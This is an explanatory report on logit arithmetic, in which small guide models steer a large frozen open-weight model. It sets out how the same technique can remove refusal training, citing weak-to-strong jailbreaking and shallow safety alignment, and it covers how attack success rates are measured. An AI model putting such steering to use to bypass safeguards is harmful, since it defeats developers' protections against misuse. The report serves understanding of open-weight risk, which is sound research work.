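# Small guide models and the removal of safeguards from large open-weight AI models

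## How language models choose words and learn to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. After a harmful request, this training makes the words of a refusal likely and the words of an answer unlikely. A second, much smaller model can shift the large model's predictions away from refusal as easily as towards it, without altering the large model itself. Many capable models are free to download, and whoever downloads one controls every step between the prediction and the finished text. How much protection, then, do refusals give once a model's parameters are public?

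### From scores to words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more often. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. At each step, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and they do not sum to a fixed total.

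The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. The result is the token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The last shows what happens if someone adds 2 to the logit of "your" and runs the softmax again.

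| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability after adding 2 to "your" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Adding an amount d to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(d), which is about 7.4 when d is 2. Adding the same amount to all the logits changes nothing, because the common factor cancels. Only the differences between logits matter, so a modest addition to one logit can turn the third choice into the first. Logit arithmetic, the technique by which a small model steers a large one, adds an amount to each token's logit, across the whole vocabulary, at every step. Some online services return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logits minus a constant (the logarithm of the sum in the formula), so a full set of them preserves the differences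 between the logits.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". It gives the same text every time, and the text tends to be bland and repetitive, so most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, a method called sampling. With sampling, "that" comes up about eight times in a hundred. The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

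A softmax over finite scores gives every token a probability above zero. *The Token Not Taken*, a 2026 paper on randomness in AI agents, notes that a sampling decoder may therefore pick a token other than the most likely one. Some decoders remove the least likely tokens before sampling, but this does not change the model's scores.

Later sections need a way to express how far apart two token distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

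D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL divergence measures how much more probable P made each token than Q did, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over tokens drawn from P. It shows how much worse Q is than P at predicting those tokens. The value is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution comes first. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the original distribution in the table to the altered one is about 0.37, and in the other direction it is about 0.46. Computing KL divergence between the same model before and after refusal training shows where in an answer the training changed the model's predictions, and much of the change is in the first few tokens.

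### How a model learns to refuse

Nearly everything a model can do comes from pretraining. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), to raise the log probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody labels the text by hand. By learning to complete text such as "The square root of 4 is", the model learns some arithmetic, and it learns some chemistry, programming and law in the same way. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no training in following or refusing instructions.

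Instruction training comes next. It uses the same next-token prediction on requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment follows, using requests with two candidate responses, one of which people or another model marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about how to embezzle money, where the preferred response declines and the rejected one starts to give advice. They also describe a further stage that trains reasoning on problems with checkable answers, which matters a great deal for capability but much less for this report. Refusal training is the part of instruction training and preference alignment that deals with harmful requests.

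Safety training targets the text a model produces. If a refusal becomes likely and advice on embezzlement becomes unlikely, the training objective is met, whether or not the parameters still encode how embezzlement works. Deleting the knowledge would also meet the objective, but training creates no pressure to do so, and deletion is hard even for people who attempt it deliberately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, relays a description of safety training as often being a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place.

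One experiment comes close to testing this directly. Few people can grade answers to harmful questions, and nobody outside the developer has a version of the model without refusals to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by training models to refuse harmless questions. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that answered 93.9% of a set of school maths problems correctly, and trained it until it refused 95.5% of them. They did the same with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. Then they removed the refusals in various ways and marked the answers. When they retrained the model on ordinary questions and answers, it performed about as well as it had at the start.

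That is good evidence, but retraining on worked answers could have re-taught some of the maths. A second arm of the study changed no parameters. The researchers reworded maths problems to mention bombs and drug deals, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 92.8% of them because of its own safety training. Attacks that changed only the wording of the request then got answers in over 99% of cases, and accuracy fell by at most 26%. Most of the ability was clearly still there. No developer has a reason to strip arithmetic out of a model, so this arm is better evidence of how refusals work than of what happened to any specifically dangerous knowledge. Together with the training objective, though, the results make suppression a much better default assumption than deletion.

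Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, in their original wording. In the main test, the model complied with none of them. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each request under ordinary settings, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their stricter automated judge counted as compliance. Newer models may well comply less often. Still, this result is what one would expect if refusal is a high probability of declining, and it is hard to explain if the model has lost the answer.

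### What an open-weight release hands over

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Such a model is usually not open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally weights, data and code released without restrictions.

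When a company offers a model as an online service, users only send and receive text, while the company computes the logits and does the sampling on its own machines. The company can also add filters to block harmful requests and answers, keep records of use, and close accounts. Refusal is therefore one safeguard among several, and the others do not depend on the model's probabilities. Even so, cleverly worded requests get past refusals in hosted models as well as open-weight ones, and some companies let customers fine-tune their models (train them further on the customer's own data), which gives those customers some of the control that open weights provide.

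Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain or edit its parameters. They can also see every logit at every step and add whatever they like to the logits before the softmax, so they can control decoding without changing any parameters. Any filter that came with the model is a separate program that they are free not to run. Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial for users to disable. They are only a little more hopeful about safeguards inside the model. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo these safeguards in any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous.

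An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

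The same freedoms are the reason to publish weights. Researchers can study a model they could never afford to train, a hospital can run one without sending records to a third party, and speakers of a small language can adapt one to it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so both the benefits and the risks concern systems close to the frontier. Once an open-weight model's filters and account checks are gone, its refusals have to provide most of the protection, but they are built into the weights, which the new owner fully controls.

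### What an attack success rate counts

Claims about how easily refusals give way nearly always come as an attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that a judge says the model complied with. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an attempt at an industry standard, computes it over responses,

attack success rate = violating responses / responses evaluated

and pairs it with the rate of unsafe responses to the same requests with no attack. The pairing matters because some models comply with a fair number of harmful requests when simply asked. A rate of 30% means little if the model started at 24%.

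The judge is usually another program, and the choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues scored the responses from one attack, across 150 combinations of request and model, in three ways. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%. A language model instructed to check for refusal and to rate how specific and convincing the answer was gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 restated the request without answering it. On a different attack, however, the language model was more lenient than the classifier, reporting a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier found no successes.

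Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, so allowing more attempts raises the success rate. An attack with a 1% chance per independent try succeeds at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time. In one study, an attack led another by 32 percentage points on one model, but trailed it by 50 when the number of searches and responses allowed was changed. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the judge and the number of attempts match.

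Even a careful judge mostly assesses whether an answer looks like compliance. Whether the answer is correct is a separate matter, and for someone trying to do harm it is the one that counts. Nikolić and colleagues measure it with what they call the jailbreak tax, a jailbreak being any attack that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears when its refusals are bypassed:

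jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / normal accuracy

The tax ranged from nearly nothing to 92%. One Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the maths problems. Under one attack its tax was 91%, so fewer than one in ten of the answers it gave were right, though every one of them counted as a successful bypass. The researchers found no clear relation between how often an attack got past refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. Even a correct answer may not be useful, because it may add nothing to what an internet search would have found.

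## How a small model steers a large frozen one

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes a lot of expensive hardware. Fine-tuning one with 7 billion is much easier, and often someone has already done it and put the result online. Logit arithmetic lets a user apply the effect of that small-scale tuning to the large model. The large model's parameters stay frozen, and the technique changes only the scores from which the system picks each token. Its developers wanted to customise models cheaply, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from tests of politeness, trivia and school maths.

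### Adding and subtracting logits

The basic method needs three models with the same vocabulary: a large model, a small untuned model, and a copy of the small model after tuning. The two small models are the guide pair. At each step, all three compute logits for the same text. Write L for the large model, T for the small tuned one and U for the small untuned one. The steered logit of token w is

z(w) = z_L(w) + z_T(w) − z_U(w)

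The system picks the next token from these logits in the usual way, and all three models continue from the longer text. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called this proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

Subtracting the untuned small model's logits from the tuned small model's leaves roughly what the tuning changed. The tuned model's logits also reflect the gaps and errors of a small model, but the untuned model has mostly the same ones, so they mostly cancel. If tuning didn't change a token's score, the difference is zero and the large model's score stays the same.

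A multiplier α, the steering strength, controls how much of the difference to add:

z(w) = z_L(w) + α (z_T(w) − z_U(w))

Since logits and log probabilities differ only by a constant, the same rule in terms of probabilities is

p(w) ∝ p_L(w) × ( p_T(w) / p_U(w) )^α

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over the vocabulary gives the final probabilities.

Suppose a large model is about to greet someone and has only three words to choose from. It usually chooses "Hello", but someone has tuned a small model to be more casual.

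| First word | Large model | Small tuned | Small untuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Hey | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Greetings | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

At α = 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.233, 0.467 and 0.100. These add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the steered column. The guide pair multiplies the large model's odds of "Hey" against "Hello" by 7, from 2 to 7 up to 2 to 1. At α = 2 it multiplies the original odds by 49, which makes them 14 to 1. Tuning did not change the small model's probability for "Greetings", so the steered probability for that word differs from the large model's only because the other two change the total.

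The result also depends on the large model's own probabilities. If the large model had given "Hello" a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, the same guide pair would lower "Hello" to 0.91 at α = 1 and to 0.63 at α = 2. "Hey" would become the most likely word only at about α = 3. A guide pair can easily change which word is most likely when the large model's probabilities are nearly equal, but it needs a large ratio or a high α when the large model strongly favors one word.

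Reordering the equation's terms gives z_T + (z_L − z_U), or the small tuned model plus whatever larger-scale pretraining adds. The result is the same, but this order makes it easier to see why the method sometimes disappoints. If larger-scale pretraining does not help with a task, steering the large model will do no better than running the small tuned model alone.

### From less toxic text to emulated fine-tuning

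The equation was first used to make a model's language less toxic. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, with an "expert" tuned on inoffensive online comments and an "anti-expert" tuned on toxic ones. The team gave the model 10,000 harmless openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. Steering cut the share of openings with at least one continuation that an automated classifier rated toxic from 52.0% to 12.8%. Guides built on the smallest version of GPT-2 did just as well on toxicity (11.8%), though their text was somewhat less fluent. The same guides also worked on a GPT-3 model available to the team only through OpenAI's online service, cutting the figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

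Human raters saw a smaller effect. Comparing single continuations side by side, they judged the steered text less toxic than plain GPT-2's 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. The classifier figures can show a larger effect because they count the worst of 25 continuations, whereas most continuations of harmless openings are harmless anyway. The headline number therefore describes rare bad outputs rather than typical ones.

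In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned one small model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Given neutral openings, GPT-2 Large wrote positive continuations half the time without steering. Steering towards the positive model raised this to 94%, and reversing the sign of α lowered it to below 4%. A pair of small models that steers a large one towards good behaviour can therefore also steer it towards bad behaviour.

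Two years later, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same equation in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, while studying what a model gets from pretraining and what it gets from fine-tuning. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines a large base model with the difference between a small tuned model and a small untuned one. This let them vary the scale of each stage separately.

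Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, as it should, but favours the wrong city. The small untuned model hasn't been trained to answer the question asked, so it spreads its probability over the year of birth and two possible cities. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's therefore favours places over years but differs little between the two cities. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one, but also tends to continue with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the year unlikely and leaves the right city as the most likely answer.

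Mitchell and colleagues tested this by using pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to steer base models from three families, the largest with 180 billion parameters. On average, steering closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the scale of the fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded the answers, which is a weakness. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although when the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of cases.

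The team also tuned two small models from the same base, one only to be helpful and one only to be harmless, and combined their differences from that base in varying proportions. Changing the proportions smoothly shifted the balance between the two traits, with no retraining. Developers normally fix that balance during training, but this method lets whoever runs the model adjust it as it generates text.

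### Why the difference carries over

A piece of theory from reinforcement learning explains why adding this particular difference makes sense. Let r(x, y) be a reward, a score for answer y to prompt x. A developer who trained a model purely to earn reward might end up with strange text that happens to score well, so the usual objective also penalises the model for moving away from its untuned version. Writing π for the probabilities a model gives to whole answers, training looks for the π that maximises

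E[ r(x, y) ] − β D(π ‖ π_U)

The expectation E is over answers drawn from π, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_U(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the total over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model's probability for each answer is the original probability scaled up or down according to the answer's reward. To check that this is the solution, we can write r in terms of π* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

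Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_U(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so differences in reward between answers depend only on the log-ratio of the tuned model to the untuned one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) used this link to introduce a popular method for tuning a model on human preferences without building a separate reward model first. Mitchell and colleagues used the link in reverse, treating the log-ratio for any tuned model, however its developer trained it, as an implicit reward. With that reward and β = 1, the solution above is exactly the tuned model.

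Up to this point the argument is only bookkeeping, since it holds for any pair of models whatsoever. It starts to do some work when the large model replaces the untuned small one in front, while the reward still comes from the small pair:

π(y | x) ∝ π_L(y | x) × π_T(y | x) / π_U(y | x)

This is the best possible result of tuning the large model on the small pair's implicit reward. The method's main assumption is that the large model would have learned the same reward if it had been tuned directly. The theory does not establish this, and only experiments can test it. A large model might learn something from the same training data that a small one cannot, and the small pair could not pass that on.

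There is a second gap, between whole answers and single tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio splits into a sum with one term per token. But sampling exactly from the formula above also requires adding up the weights of all possible answers, and that total does not split by token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 answers of 100 tokens. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning instead rescale the probabilities to sum to one at every token, which is easy but gives a slightly different distribution.

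A two-word greeting shows the difference between the token-by-token method and the exact formula. Suppose the large model starts with "Hello" or "Hey", half the time each. The two small models give the same probabilities as each other for the first word and for whatever follows "Hey", so the guide pair has no direct effect at those steps. After "Hello", the large model gives "there" 0.9 and "again" 0.1, the untuned small model gives them 0.5 each, and the tuned small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Under the token-by-token method, half of the greetings start with "Hello". Under the exact formula, "Hello there" has a weight of 0.81, "Hello again" 0.01 and everything beginning with "Hey" 0.50, so 62% of greetings start with "Hello". The token-by-token method gives a lower share because it picks the first word without accounting for the extra weight the guide pair gives to "there", which the large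 model already favors after "Hello".

If the large model were identical to the small untuned one, the rescaling would do nothing and the two methods would agree. The error comes from the differences between the models, which are also the reason to use a large one. The guide pair does give some information about how the answer will turn out. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that partway through an answer, the log-ratio so far tracks the reward a well-tuned model can expect by the end. But that model is the small one, and the large model may finish the answer differently.

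### What a 7B pair did for a 70B model

The proxy-tuning paper by Liu and colleagues still provides the most informative test of the basic equation. Meta had released Llama 2 in several sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model with full instruction and safety training. The researchers used the 7B chat and base models as a guide pair for the 70B base model and compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. All figures are percentages.

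| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B base, steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

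On average, steering closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model, but the results varied a lot by task. The steered model did about as well as Meta's chat model on toxicity and open-ended instructions, and it did better on the open questions, which raises the average. In maths, steering closed only a little over half of the gap.

The low starting point also makes the method look more effective than it is. Base models do badly on these tests largely because they do not respond to instructions, and the 7B chat model fixes most of that on its own. A steered model ten times its size scored three to nine points higher than the 7B chat model alone on the four tests with room to improve. That is a real gain and required no training, but it is much smaller than the 88% figure suggests.

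Steering worked less well for computer code. The researchers steered the 13B and 70B base models with a 7B model that Meta had trained further on code. This improved both large models, but in three of four comparisons the steered model did worse than the 7B code model alone. The second way of ordering the equation explains why. The steered model is the code model plus the advantage of general pretraining at a larger scale, and that advantage seems to add little to a model that has already specialised.

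The method worked better on narrow tasks. With a guide tuned specifically on maths problems, the 70B model reached 53.9%, against 67.9% for direct tuning. On trivia it almost matched direct tuning, with 62.7% against 63.1%. The maths guide had also learned from its training data to put four hash symbols before the final answer. The steered models did this in over 99.7% of their answers, although they would hardly ever have done it without the guide. So a guide can move a token from near the bottom of the large model's distribution to the top, if tuning changed the small model's probabilities enough.

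Steering mostly affected certain kinds of token. In maths answers from the 13B model, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the reasoning, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it states the result. On misleading questions, the tokens that gained most belonged to phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide", which begins a refusal. Raising α made answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at α = 0.4. The researchers suspect that stronger steering made the model more likely to decline. A pair of small models can therefore add refusal to a large model's behaviour, and later experiments used the same arithmetic to remove it.

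The guides add relatively little computation. Each token requires one pass through the large model and one through each small one, so a 7B pair adds about a fifth to the computation of a 70B model. Mitchell and colleagues made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast, without changing the output, by drafting several tokens in advance with the small tuned model and then checking them all at once with the full combination. This works because the two make nearly the same predictions for most tokens and differ sharply on only a few.

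### Reward models as guides

A reward model can also serve as the guide, in place of a pair of language models. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and much preference training relies on one. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that use reward models, distinguishes outcome reward models, which score an answer as a whole, from process reward models, which score the steps along the way. Outcome models are widespread, and a method called ARGS uses them directly. For each likely next token, ARGS adds the token to the text so far, scores the fragment, and adds that score to the large model's log probability.

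An outcome model is trained only on pairs of complete answers. Training pushes the score of the better answer above the score of the worse one, but doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may assign any score to an unfinished answer. In the paper's extreme example, the score is zero until the last token, when the whole reward arrives. Such a model fits its training data perfectly but gives no guidance on any earlier token.

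One way around this is to finish the answer separately for every candidate token and score the results, but this is very slow. With a 7B model and a 7B reward model, one such method, Transfer-Q, took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, even with a lookahead of only 20 tokens.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, solve the problem by changing the form of the reward. Their reward model is itself a language model, and an answer's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens:

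r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

The training data are the same as before. But the probabilities at each step must sum to one, so the model can no longer hold back the entire score until the end. If answers that open with a thank-you tend to score higher, the thank-you itself has to get a higher probability. This form costs nothing in generality, because any reward function is equal to a log probability of this kind plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Steering then looks familiar:

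p(w) ∝ p_L(w) × p_r(w)^(1/β)

The single factor p_r replaces the ratio between the tuned and untuned guides. Rescaling at each token is still an approximation, as it is with a guide pair.

The change made a large difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM's answers beat those of ARGS 65% of the time and lost 26%, and they were about as good as answers from a model tuned directly with DPO (48% wins, 45% losses). Both GenARM and ARGS took 7 seconds to write 128 tokens, but when Xu and colleagues used ARGS for longer answers, its output often became gibberish, as one might expect if the scores of fragments mean very little. A 7B GenARM guide recovered more than 70% of the improvement that a 70B model gained from preference training.

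Rashid and colleagues fixed this differently, by training an ordinary reward model on partial answers and labelling the opening of a better answer as better too. The method works well, but they show that the resulting token choices correspond to a ratio of two differently trained models, so they cannot exactly match those of any single model.

When a new base model replaces an old one, it normally has to be fine-tuned again. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a reward network that can be reused. The method freezes a small base model, adds the reward network's output to its log probabilities, and adjusts only the reward network until the combination predicts the training data. The same network is then attached to a different base model. This takes one extra model instead of the two that emulated fine-tuning needs. On maths and instruction-following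 tests with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, it was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and used less time and memory.

Chijiwa and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and the reward is never too extreme, then the difference between the two steered models is at most on the order of √ε. This bound is too loose to help much when the new model is much larger or better than the old one, so the case for reuse is mainly experimental. Where reuse works, a developer can train a guide once and apply it to each later release that uses the same vocabulary.

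### Guides that use a different vocabulary

The equation adds scores for matching tokens, but different model families usually divide text into different tokens. For several years, this mostly limited guides to steering models from their own family. Researchers have since found ways around this limit.

Weak-to-strong search steers the large model without changing its scores. The large model writes several short candidate continuations, and the guide pair ranks them by the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned model. The system keeps the best and repeats. Because only text passes between the models, they can have different vocabularies, and the system doesn't need the large model's logits. Zhou and colleagues used 7B guides to improve Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which already had full chat training. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct rose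 from 16.0% to 20.1%. The guides themselves won only about 10% of the time, so a weak model can still usefully guide a stronger one. The gains are modest, though, and the search can only choose among continuations that the large model proposes.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the mismatch by working with bytes instead of tokens. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text, and a plain English letter takes up one. To find the probability that the next byte is "h", the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would continue the text with an "h". The text so far may break off in the middle of a token, so the method also keeps track of every valid way to divide the last few characters into tokens. This adds less than one token's worth of computation on average. All models share the same 256 possible bytes,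 so the logit equation applies again.

The team then used a pair of 1B models from the Allen Institute for AI to steer the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On school maths, the large model's score rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small tuned model alone. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small one. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so the base model was probably failing at the answer format as much as at the questions, and some of the gain likely came from better formatting. But the steered model still answered far more questions correctly than the small tuned model did, and the extra knowledge can only have come from the large model. The method is slower because it generates text byte by byte, which takes several times as many steps as generating it token by token.

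### Transferring long reasoning

Long reasoning is a harder test than tone or format, which are visible in a few words at a time. A model that reasons well tries an approach, notices a mistake, goes back and checks its result, sometimes over thousands of tokens. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small guide could make a large model reason this way when it did not do so on its own. The method, ThinkLogit, is the ordinary equation with α = 1. The tuned guide was a 1.5B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, and the target was Qwen2.5-32B, about 21 times the guide's size.

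The target's average score over six tests in maths, science and coding rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative improvement of 21.5%. The guide alone averaged 33.1%, so the combination scored higher than either model alone. In a typical intervention, the target is about to move on with "Now", but the guide pair makes "Wait" the most likely next word, and the target then goes back over its work. Forcing the target to write more by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop did not have the same effect and often made it repeat itself.

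A fully tuned 32B model averaged 60.2%, so steering closed 30% of the gap. On some tests the large model contributed very little. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the steered model scored 19.2%, while its small guide scored 18.8% alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the guide on the target's own mistakes, which raised the overall improvement to 24.2%. That training used only maths problems, and the extra benefit did not extend to coding.

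The same 1.5B guide also improved the maths scores of models from three other families, including the 70B Llama 3.3, after the researchers matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other model's vocabulary. The largest gain was 25.9 percentage points. Running the three models one after another slowed the 32B model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second, but running them in parallel would recover most of the lost speed.

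How much a small guide can transfer seems to depend on the task and on how much larger the target model is. With the same Llama 2 chat pair, proxy-tuning closed 77% of the maths gap for the 13B model but only 53% for the 70B one. On trivia it closed more of the gap for the larger model, 98% compared with 84%, perhaps because the guide mainly has to pass on a way of answering and the large model supplies the facts. GenARM's 7B guide did better than direct preference training at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B and fell clearly short at 70B. So far, manner and willingness to answer seem to carry over much more completely than skill. The largest target in any of these studies is the 180B Falcon model from 2023, so the results do not establish how well the method would work on the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

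## Why refusals are easy to shift

Refusals nearly always begin with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 2023 chat model used as a guide in the proxy-tuning experiments, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests. One of Google's Gemma models opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the models' safety depends mostly on these openings. Refusal training had greatly changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens of an answer but changed later predictions much less. They called this shallow safety alignment.

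### Measuring the change token by token

The evidence comes from comparing two models, one with refusal training and one without. Researchers give both models the same harmful request, followed by a prewritten harmful answer, and measure the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The higher the divergence, the more the training changed the prediction at that position. If training had taught the model to break off halfway through a harmful answer, the divergence would stay high throughout the answer.

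Qi and colleagues found that, for both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged sharply from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model, which had not been trained to refuse.

In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy they had trained to comply. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between the two models started high and fell as the answer went on. This comparison isolates refusals better than one between a chat model and its base model, which also differ in tone and format. The two models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the answer got longer. So the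 words that begin an answer are often near the top of the refusing model's list, and a guide model only has to reorder them.

These measurements are dated, because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a weaker form of the pattern in a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later on, so more than a quarter of the initial difference remained. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of the divergence, early and late, probably reflects style and has little to do with safety.

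A simpler experiment shows how much the opening of a reply matters. Qi and colleagues started the replies of base models, which had no refusal training, with a short refusal phrase and let the models continue. Without the phrase, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With it, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Supplying the beginning of a harmful answer had the opposite effect on the chat models, raising their rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

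A model can still distinguish harmful from harmless text after the first few words of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through harmful answers by inserting the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. The activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the answer went on, while the activity at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So "a few tokens deep" is a fair description of what refusal training does to the output, but the model can still compute that the text is harmful without this changing what it writes next.

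### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Refusals are easy to shift partly because the training data contain few answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. People who write example answers for training do not naturally write them this way. A model that trains on its own answers soon learns to open with a refusal, so it then hardly ever produces a half-finished harmful answer that training could penalize.

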